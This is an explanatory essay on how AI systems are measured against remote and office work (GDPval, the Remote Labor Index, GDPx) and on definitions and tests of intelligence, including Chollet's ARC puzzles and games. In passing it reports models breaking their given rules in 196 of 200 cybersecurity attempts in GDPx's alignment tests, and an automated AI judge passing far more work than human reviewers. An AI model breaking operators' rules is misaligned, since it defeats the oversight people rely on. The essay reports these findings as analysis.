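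The main reason is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that typically produce a text, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly produce things to look at or listen to, partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that evaluators could not easily judge in a web viewer, such as the hidden server side of a website. Brand and Burnham point out that current models are generally weaker at this kind of work than at text. The agents also had to use free alternatives to programs like Photoshop, which doesn't run on their Linux desktop.

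Brand and Burnham also mention project length. Models do worse on longer tasks within GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stay flat or rise slightly with the time a person needs. Models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a skilled person hours. Length therefore explains little of the gap. The finding is also a reason not to apply time horizons, which rate AI by the length of task it can complete, to remote work in general.

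A stricter standard of acceptance doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its GDPval comparisons, and experts considered 29% of the losing products unfit for use, or roughly 17% of everything it produced. If GDPval had counted every usable product as a success, GPT-5 would have scored over 80% instead of 40%, and the gap between that score and its 1.7% on freelance projects would have been even larger.

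Neither test samples remote work fairly. GDPval leaves out tasks that require proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work such as tutoring and project management. Freelance projects also differ from most salaried work because clients hand them over in self-contained pieces.

A low automation rate also does not show that a system falls short of the median worker. The AI has to match products made by specialists in each field, so an experienced bookkeeper would probably score close to zero. A low rate is stronger evidence against the claim that one system can fill nearly any remote job. An employer filling a single job should look at scores on similar work.

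### From tasks to a job

Even perfect scores on GDPval's tasks for an occupation would not show that a system could hold the job. Under the 60% rule, an occupation counts as digital even if up to 40% of its work is not. GDPval includes registered nurses, for example. A model may assess photographs of skin lesions as well as a nurse does, but it can't change a dressing.

In an entirely digital job, the steps depend on each other. Suppose closing a firm's monthly accounts takes ten steps, such as collecting the invoices, recording them and reconciling the bank statement, and the accounts are right only if every step is. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With a hundred steps, it would get them all right about 0.6% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it would need to get each step right about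 99.95% of the time.

People aren't right 99.95% of the time either. They manage long jobs because they and their colleagues notice mistakes and fix them. Let p be the chance of getting a step right at the first attempt, c the chance that a check catches a mistake, and r the chance that a second attempt then succeeds. If the check never rejects correct work, each step ends up right with probability

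p + (1 − p) × c × r.

If an AI gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, retries also work 95% of the time, and a check catches every mistake, each step comes out right 99.75% of the time and the whole job 97.5% of the time. If the check catches only half the mistakes, the job comes out right 77% of the time. A retry helps much less when the AI made the mistake because it doesn't understand the task. If the check catches every mistake but a retry works only one time in five, the job comes out right 66% of the time.

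The timing of the check also matters. If someone looks only at the finished accounts and has the system redo the whole month when anything is wrong, a perfect check and one retry raise the figure from 60% to 84%. Checking after every step gave 97.5%, because a mistake in one step didn't spoil the other nine.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the system can look better without it. If all its mistakes occurred in the 5% of months with a foreign-currency transaction, it would get the other 95% entirely right, and the firm could give the difficult months to a person. A score of 95% per step is therefore compatible with either 60% or 95% of jobs done correctly, so an employer has to know how the mistakes cluster.

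Checking costs time. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who has the model try a task once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time for reviewing, H the time she needs to do the task unaided and w the chance that the model's product is good enough. Their averages were 109 minutes for R and 404 for H. GPT-5 took only a few minutes and had a w of 39%, which gives about 360 minutes, so she works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, she would have been slower than without any AI. On these figures the break-even point is a w of about 28%.

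If she has the model try again until the product is good enough, she needs 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) / w. For GPT-5, that makes her 1.39 times as fast. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unlikely for a task that the model can't do at all. Patwardhan and colleagues note, however, that she might improve her instructions between attempts.

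Even a model that always succeeded would make her only about 3.6 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes checking everything. She would become a full-time reviewer, and the firm would still employ her. Brand and Burnham expect something similar if AI reaches very high benchmark scores. They think people would spend more of their day planning, delegating and verifying, as many programmers already do, but AI would not replace whole jobs. To replace the expert, a system has to be reliable enough that the firm can stop checking most of its work. The formula leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which could outweigh many saved hours, but it also leaves out the time managers spend reviewing people's work.

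Another AI could do the checking, but it may accept work that people would reject. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index improved results, which suggests that models can find some of each other's mistakes. But when the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people passed 8.3%. The judge had been about right on older models because its developers had adjusted it to match human verdicts on them.

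For example, the client in one of GPT-5.5's projects wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A reviewer finds this out by opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, which is the kind of work that current agents do badly. In the formula above, c may therefore be lowest for the mistakes that the system is most likely to make.

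### Trials at work

A new employee rarely gets all the information she needs in one message. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. A person would ask someone, but in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index the system can't, because it receives one request and hands in one result. These benchmarks therefore don't test the office work that depends on asking questions, including finding out that the manager wanted something other than what she wrote.

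A real job also depends on context built up over weeks. The bookkeeper knows that one supplier always invoices twice and that the owner wants to hear about any payment above a certain sum. Some benchmarks imitate part of this context. APEX-Agents, by the company Mercor, gives models tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law in a file system full of irrelevant documents. Brand and Burnham report a top score of 30% in February 2026, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. The tasks' creators deliberately made them hard for models, so they may be harder than ordinary work.

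GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, puts agents in simulated workplaces with a default limit of eight hours per task. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, software, biology, law and finance. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent must find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. Overall, the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 10.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the state of the art in professional work for the model of that name, which came third with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above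 zero in finance.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and without the three fields where the filters intervened, GPT-6 Astra comes first. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and they have a commercial interest in work that models can't do yet. To compare the 12% with a median hire, one would need to know how much of the same work a junior associate finishes in eight hours. Still, GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the model that reached 84.9% on GDPval, so much of the office work that GDPval leaves out seems hard for current systems.

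GDPx is still a simulation, but an accounting firm could run a real trial by giving newly hired bookkeepers the books of ten clients for three months and an AI system the books of ten similar clients. Everyone has the same manager and software, and communicates only in writing, so that the manager doesn't know which work is the AI's. An outside accountant then audits all the books without knowing who kept them. The firm counts the mistakes and the hours that the manager and other colleagues spent explaining and correcting things. If the AI makes no more mistakes than the new bookkeepers but needs twice as much of the manager's time, it isn't yet the equivalent of a median hire, though it may be worth having at a low enough price.

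Responsibility is harder to build into a trial. A bookkeeper who hides a serious mistake may lose her job, which gives her a reason to admit when she isn't sure about an entry. An AI system doesn't face that risk, and its employer or developer would have to answer for the damage. The auditor could allow for this by penalizing a mistake much less if the system had flagged it as doubtful. Obeying instructions should count too. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the rules they had been given in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. A firm would dismiss an employee who broke its rules far less often than that.

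A three-month trial might also be too slow to help buyers much. If the accounting firm had started testing GPT-6 Astra when it came out in September 2026, the trial would still have been running on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

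## What does it mean to define intelligence as the ability to learn?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the process that produces skills, and argues that a machine's skill does not show that it can learn. A trial at an accounting firm can show that a system keeps the books well, but it reveals little about how the system acquired that skill. This hardly matters with people, since anyone who is good at bookkeeping must be able to learn. In the same way, a woman who plays chess like a champion has shown that she can learn difficult things. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played that well because its engineers had built it to play chess, and it could do nothing else. By Chollet's definition, the process that produced its skill took place in the engineers' minds.

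### Buying skill

Chollet says a developer can "buy" skill for a system by building in knowledge before it starts learning, which he calls giving it priors, or by training it on enormous amounts of data. He imagines a program that keeps a table of every situation it has seen and the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Such a program barely generalises, yet it could master any video game, because a game can generate as much data as the developer likes. A program with a table of fifty million correctly recorded invoices might likewise do very well on a bookkeeping exam, then fail when a firm introduced an account that wasn't in the table.

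His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It also could play only a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Skill is still worth measuring, and Chollet accepts that performance is the right standard when one only wants the task done as specified. A firm whose invoices never change could be well served by the table. Performance on a specified task is not enough when a system has to cope with situations that neither it nor its developer foresaw. Chollet includes the developer because a programmer who anticipates a hundred special cases could otherwise pass off her own foresight as the machine's.

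He also compared the deep learning models of 2019 to the lookup table, but he left open that later models might generalise better. He held that no score on a familiar task, however high, could by itself show that they did. One would also have to know what the system had started with and how much practice it had needed.

### Universal intelligence

An older formal definition takes no account of what a system started with. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on dozens of informal definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

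Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a game, problem or world that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, according to probabilities that a computer could calculate. V(π, μ), which Legg and Hutter cap at 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all of these infinitely many environments, and the result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

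One of their sample environments is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether the coins will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one. If they are heavily biased towards heads, she should guess two, but she can only discover the bias by watching how they fall.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit in an environment's shortest description. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but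 that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. The formula likewise gives higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations.

For example, suppose three invented environments have shortest descriptions of 2, 5 and 10 bits, so that their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. An agent that collects half the reward in each of the three scores 0.14. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score for the same reason. They rank it below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which action has brought reward after each observation, because the crude program collects some reward in a great many environments.

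A drawback of this weighting is that success at any particular human job has almost no effect on the score. A program that simulated a bookkeeping job would be very long. Even if it were only 100 bits longer than the program for some simple game, the job would count for about 10^30 times less. An agent that could hold such a job would presumably do well at simple games too, but most of its score would come from the games. Legg and Hutter don't claim to know how a person would score. They suggest that the human brain is quite specialised for processing sensory input, and that people may not be far ahead of some machine learning algorithms.

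Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment would require checking what every shorter program produces. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every K by at most a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

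*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that the original definition of universal intelligence, Υ, isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. It suggests estimating Υ by generating random programs as environments and testing the agent in each. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), the formula still measures intelligence if it is restricted to a smaller set of environments. That makes testing easier, but someone has to choose the set, and much of the appeal of universal intelligence was that it didn't require such a choice.

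The formula doesn't mention learning, but an agent must still learn because it doesn't know which environment it is in. The coin player who notices the bias after five rounds earns more than one who needs fifty. Legg and Hutter accept that their measure therefore rewards agents that learn quickly from data. They don't count computing resources, because they argue that a rat that could learn as well as a human wouldn't be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They would also see nothing wrong with a developer raising an agent's score by building in a great deal of useful knowledge about simple environments, because they don't care what is inside the agent.

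### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet does see something wrong with it, and his own measure divides a system's achievement by what the system was given. He calls the result skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is the average, over those tasks, of

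ω × θ × Σ prob(C) × GD / (P + E).

The scope is the set of tasks used to compare systems. θ is the skill level that counts as good enough at a task, and ω is the value one places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that a system goes through in training. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to θ, each weighted by its probability, so a system that reaches θ only half the time loses half the credit.

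The other three terms refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough, which one can think of as the ideal solution.

- P stands for priors, the share of the ideal solution that the system already contains before training. Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that learns bookkeeping pays almost nothing for knowing Roman history.
- E stands for experience. At each step of training, it adds the information about the ideal solution that the new example offers and the system doesn't yet have.
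- GD stands for generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the ideal solution that is still missing if one has the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. If GD is zero, the training covered everything that comes up later, and there was nothing to generalise.

The experience term, E, penalizes slow learners more than it may seem to. Chollet describes a fast learner that absorbs what it needs from the first ten steps of a curriculum and a slow one that needs a hundred. If both go through all hundred steps, every step counts toward the slow learner's E, but only the first ten count toward the fast learner's, because the other ninety contain nothing new to it.

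In this heavily simplified example with invented numbers, three systems learn to assign a firm's invoices to the right accounts, and all reach 95% accuracy on new invoices. The fast learner needs 10 examples and the slow learner 10,000. Both start with half of the ideal solution, and each example provides another 1% of it. The third system, the specialist, also needs 10 examples, but its developer has already built in 90% of the solution, so each example adds only half a percent. We can leave out ω, θ and the probability of success if they are the same for all three.

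| System | Examples | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Specialist | 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three systems would tie on an exam, but the fast learner scores about 170 times as high as the slow one on Chollet's measure. This is less than the 1,000-fold difference in their examples because the measure also counts the half that both started with. The example favors the slow learner by giving it the same GD. A program that fits 10,000 invoices would probably need little change to handle new ones, so its real GD would be lower and the gap wider.

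The specialist learned from as few examples as the fast learner but scores about thirteen times lower. Its built-in knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by raising P and by leaving little to generalise. If we counted only the examples, the two systems would seem equally good at learning.

An employer with 10,000 old invoices might not care how the three systems differ, because all of them will serve her equally well and she will choose the cheapest. She will care when she opens a new kind of account and has only ten examples to show them.

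The measure also gives people less credit for success that draws on what they already know. A bookkeeper with twenty years of experience will pick up a new tax form faster than a beginner, but the formula discounts her success because much of what she needs is already in P. This is reasonable for comparing two minds as learners, but less so as an account of what people mean by intelligence, which usually includes making good use of what one knows. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. That seems about right. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the only correct one.

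Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because P, E and GD all depend on shortest programs. In practice, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors, setting a level of skill that both can reach, and counting how much experience each needs to get there. For comparisons with people, the priors should be close to what humans have from birth. He takes his list of these priors from developmental psychology: a basic grasp of objects, of agents with goals, of small numbers, and of simple geometry. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to apply these rules.

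Language models are hard to fit into this scheme. Suppose a model sees ten coded invoices in its prompt and handles the eleventh correctly. If only the ten examples count, it is a very good learner. But it may have seen millions of similar records in training, and Chollet's formula counts those against it too. Whether they count as priors or experience makes a large difference, because P can't exceed 1, while E has no upper limit and can reach 100 for a slow learner. The same problem arises with people, because the evolution of the brain could also be counted as experience. Chollet treats what evolution supplied as priors, which is sensible but favors humans.

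### A learner instead of a finished worker

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, drew a practical conclusion from similar ideas in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead (quoted in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). In his view, the idea of AGI and the practice of training models on vast amounts of text had "overshot the target". He would like to build a system that resembles a super-intelligent 15-year-old who doesn't know much but is an excellent and eager student.

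Developers would therefore not have to finish such a system before releasing it. An employer would take it on like a trainee, and it would learn the job by doing it. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever's New Playbook for AGI*, a newsletter summary of the interview, describes a system that can learn every job extremely fast and becomes superintelligent through deployment. Presumably it would combine what it learned in thousands of jobs, which no single person could do. Sutskever uses "AGI" for something that already has the knowledge, but on the learning definition, his 15-year-old would be an AGI from the start, and so would people.

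Sutskever thinks current models are very different from this student. He compares two people who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever considers today's models an extreme version of the first, since developers collect every programming problem they can find, create variations, and train the models on all of them.

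Sutskever also suspects that companies design their training with benchmarks in mind because they want good scores at release. This would be buying skill in Chollet's sense, though Sutskever thinks it happens inadvertently. It could explain why a model that excels at hard tests can also fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

The comparison doesn't explain the second student's lead. When Patel asked what she had done before her 100 hours, Sutskever said only that such people have "it". He argued that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but has a deeper understanding of what she knows and avoids mistakes that models make. He conceded that evolution may have given people an advantage. If so, part of what looks like faster learning is due to better priors, and the student's lead would be smaller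 under Chollet's formula. Sutskever also has a stake in the question, because his company is betting on finding a better way for models to learn.

Deploying a learner is also risky. A trainee bookkeeper's mistakes cost money, but a trainee doctor's can kill, so hospitals supervise trainee doctors for years. Chollet mentions that risk efficiency could be added to his measure for cases where gaining experience is dangerous. It would matter a great deal for Sutskever's student. A system that needs 100 patients to learn a procedure may be a much better learner than one that needs 10,000, but still put those patients at unacceptable risk while it learns.

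### What "any task" can mean

No system could satisfy the learning definition if it demanded "any task" without adding "as people can". All learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally, a result known as the No Free Lunch theorem. Learning works only when the past is some guide to the future. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every string is equally likely. Even after a thousand ones, the next digit is a zero half the time, so no method beats a coin toss.

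Chollet points out that the theorem has little relevance to our universe, whose laws make some problems far more likely than others. It doesn't undermine Legg and Hutter's definition either, because they give simple environments more weight instead of treating all environments equally.

"As people can" also needs limits. Most adults can learn chess, but hardly any can learn to play like a grandmaster, so the definition has to specify the required level of skill. It also has to limit the data, because Chollet's lookup table can "learn" any task for which someone can supply unlimited examples, and few people would call that general intelligence. A workable version would make efficiency part of the definition by requiring a system to reach the level of, say, the median practitioner with about as much instruction and practice as a person needs.

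Even with these limits, one can object that people aren't general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make this objection most fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of the paper's four authors, Yann LeCun, had called human intelligence very specialised years before. They argue that people seem general only because they draw up the list of tasks themselves. Evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, and they are very bad at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Bats navigate by echo, which people can't do well.

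Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because Hassabis and Musk's reasoning would also apply to an old laptop. It can run any program, given enough time and memory, but nobody considers it generally intelligent for that reason.

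A better reply points to what people have achieved. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, makes this case before questioning the value of general intelligence on other grounds. Humans evolved on the African savannah, but they have settled in deserts, tundra and rainforest, developed mathematics and travelled beyond the Earth. Klotz describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability" that helps its owner acquire other capabilities. This doesn't show that people can learn everything, but evolution can't have prepared them for algebra in particular, so they can learn well beyond the tasks that shaped them.

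Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI. They argue that a definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each existing one fails at least one of these tests. A definition that requires covering everything computable is infeasible with finite resources. Definitions based on human abilities or paid work are inconsistent, because they call a limited range "general". Definitions based on performance are impossible to assess, because the list of tasks is endless.

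They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry, will do each of them less well.

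Chollet could accept nearly all of Goldfeder and colleagues' evidence, since he made the same point in 2019 with better examples than Carlsen. People can solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and fail in four. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb mountains and do many things her body didn't evolve to do, and we call her fit even though she would die at once on the surface of Venus. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. The phrase is no more contradictory than "general practitioner", which describes a doctor who doesn't perform brain surgery.

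Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles Chollet's more than any other, and where it differs from his, it is mostly weaker. Speed of adaptation can be inflated as easily as skill. The specialist in the invoice example would adapt very quickly because it already knew 90% of the answer. The slow learner might get through its 10,000 examples in a minute on a large computer while a clerk took an hour over ten, so it would be the better learner if only time were measured. Ruling this out requires taking priors and experience into account, as Chollet does. Measuring adaptation also requires a sample of tasks, so the problem of the endless list returns. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

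The case for specialists may well be right about finished products, since a program that only folds proteins will probably beat one that does everything, but something has to produce those specialists. A single learner that could turn itself into a protein folder, a bookkeeper or a translator as needed would be general in the sense that the learning definition requires. Chollet's formalism separates the intelligent system from the "skill programs" it generates, so a general system can generate specialised programs. Specialisation would undermine the learning definition only if each kind of task needed its own kind of learner. Goldfeder and colleagues lean towards this view, since they doubt that any single architecture will be best for everything, but they treat the best route to fast adaptation as an open research question.

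Altman could reply more simply that nobody hires a co-worker to navigate by echo or to beat a computer at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues stress that humans are very useful without being general. An employer could therefore agree that the system Altman described isn't "general" and still want it. Their own standard, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, would be much harder to meet because it requires a system to surpass people at everything people can do. A machine that could learn any remote job to the level of a median practitioner, but never got any better, would transform the labour market without meeting that standard.

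## How can one test the ability to learn?

Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's formula, so a practical test of learning has to hold prior knowledge and experience constant instead of measuring them. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to do this in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he later co-founded, has extended it into a series of three tests: ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. AI systems have gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on each of them, most recently in less than six months.

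### Puzzles made of coloured squares

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the test taker typically sees two to six pairs of grids with coloured cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of such rules, including moving objects as if gravity pulled them and deleting everything except the largest structure.

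The puzzles control for prior knowledge by requiring only what nearly everyone has, such as a grasp of objects and basic geometry, so knowing a lot of law or history doesn't help. They control for experience because each task has a different rule and only a few examples, and the tasks that count for the official score are secret. A system may still have practised on a million similar puzzles before the test, and its score would not reveal that.

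Language models did badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Specialised programs did better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with the help of models that kept training during the test.

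Scores rose sharply in December 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

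ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score as 60%. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% and that the best commercial model at the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Seven months later, Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

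The ARC Prize Foundation argues in its paper that these gains are partly real, because reasoning models can adapt to some unfamiliar tasks, which earlier language models couldn't do. It says ARC-AGI-1 showed this change before any other benchmark. But the foundation also suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on puzzles very much like the secret ones. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. With millions of puzzles, this training may cover the possible rules so densely that a secret task is hardly new to the model, even though nobody has leaked it.

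Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently learned ARC's format before it was tested. ARC's software represents colours as numbers, and while solving a task the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. This doesn't show that it had seen the secret tasks or learned their rules in advance.

Cognizant's result is stronger evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability. The company trained a small model from scratch on ARC data alone, in a little over four hours on one chip. It says the model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, which is close to o3's lower score on a different set of tasks. A single copy solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. The model can't do anything besides these puzzles, so in Chollet's terms its developers "bought" the skill. This doesn't show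 that o3 or Opus 5 got their scores the same way, but their scores alone can't rule it out.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model is told to win, but not how to win or what the keys do.

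In the game tu93, for example, the player moves through a maze that contains guards and moving patrols. A newcomer doesn't know which coloured shape she controls, which shapes are dangerous or where she is supposed to go. She has to find out by trying things and watching what happens. The first level of every game is meant to be an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what she has learned. The grid puzzles required only the ability to infer a rule, while the games also test exploration and the choice of goals.

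The designers again tried to hold prior knowledge constant. They allowed intuitive physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals, but no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the test. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

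To prevent success by luck, ARC Prize ran random players for up to a million steps and required that none complete any level after the tutorial. Twenty-five of the games are public. The other 110 are secret and deliberately harder, with different mechanics, so that practice on the public games helps less. ARC Prize uses 55 of the secret games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its contest.

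The Foundation set the standard by testing people. It paid members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco, where ten or more people played each game for the first time. It kept only games that at least two people finished.

### Counting actions

The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four people complete a level in 18, 24, 30 and 70 actions. The human baseline is the upper median of those who finished, which means the third-fastest when there are four or five of them, so here it is 30. For each level that an AI completes, its score is

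(human baseline / AI's actions)².

An AI that also needs 30 actions scores 100%. If it needs 60, it scores (30/60)² = 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 9%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline, or 150 actions here, so a completed level always scores at least 4%, while an uncompleted level scores zero. An AI that finished in 10 actions would score 115%, because a cap limits the reward for shortcuts. The formula printed in the paper squares the capped ratio and would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.

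The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an AI that completes only the first four levels at the human baseline gets 10/15, or 67%. If it needs twice as many actions as people on those levels, it gets only 17%. No game can contribute more than 100%, and the final score is the average over all games. A score of 25% can mean that a system finished a quarter of the games efficiently, or that it finished all of them with twice as many actions as people needed.

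Without squaring, a system that tries everything until something works would get a lot of credit for very little understanding. The number of actions is also a reasonable measure of experience, since the player learns something about the game from each one. In this respect, the rule is a practical version of the experience term in Chollet's formula.

The score leaves out other things that he wanted to count. It ignores reasoning, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a model may think for any length of time before each move, while testers asked people to finish after about 20 minutes. The score also ignores how much a model learned in training. If a developer trained a model on a million home-made games, the model would need fewer actions to understand the next one, and this would count as faster learning.

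### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This figure uses a slightly more lenient scoring rule that the Foundation adopted in April 2026. The earlier rule used the second-best person on each level as the baseline, which could be almost unbeatable if that person had made one lucky early choice. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

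Opus 4.6 would have done badly even if the scoring formula had ignored the number of actions. Every completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, so a score of 0.50% means that the model completed at most 12.5% of the levels by weight.

The format may have been part of the problem. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, replacing the grids with short strings of characters and keeping the logic as similar as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level in text. The text versions weren't exact matches, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the secret ones. Still, if a model can discover a game's rules in text, it may fail on the grid version because it misreads the grid, rather than because it can't learn.

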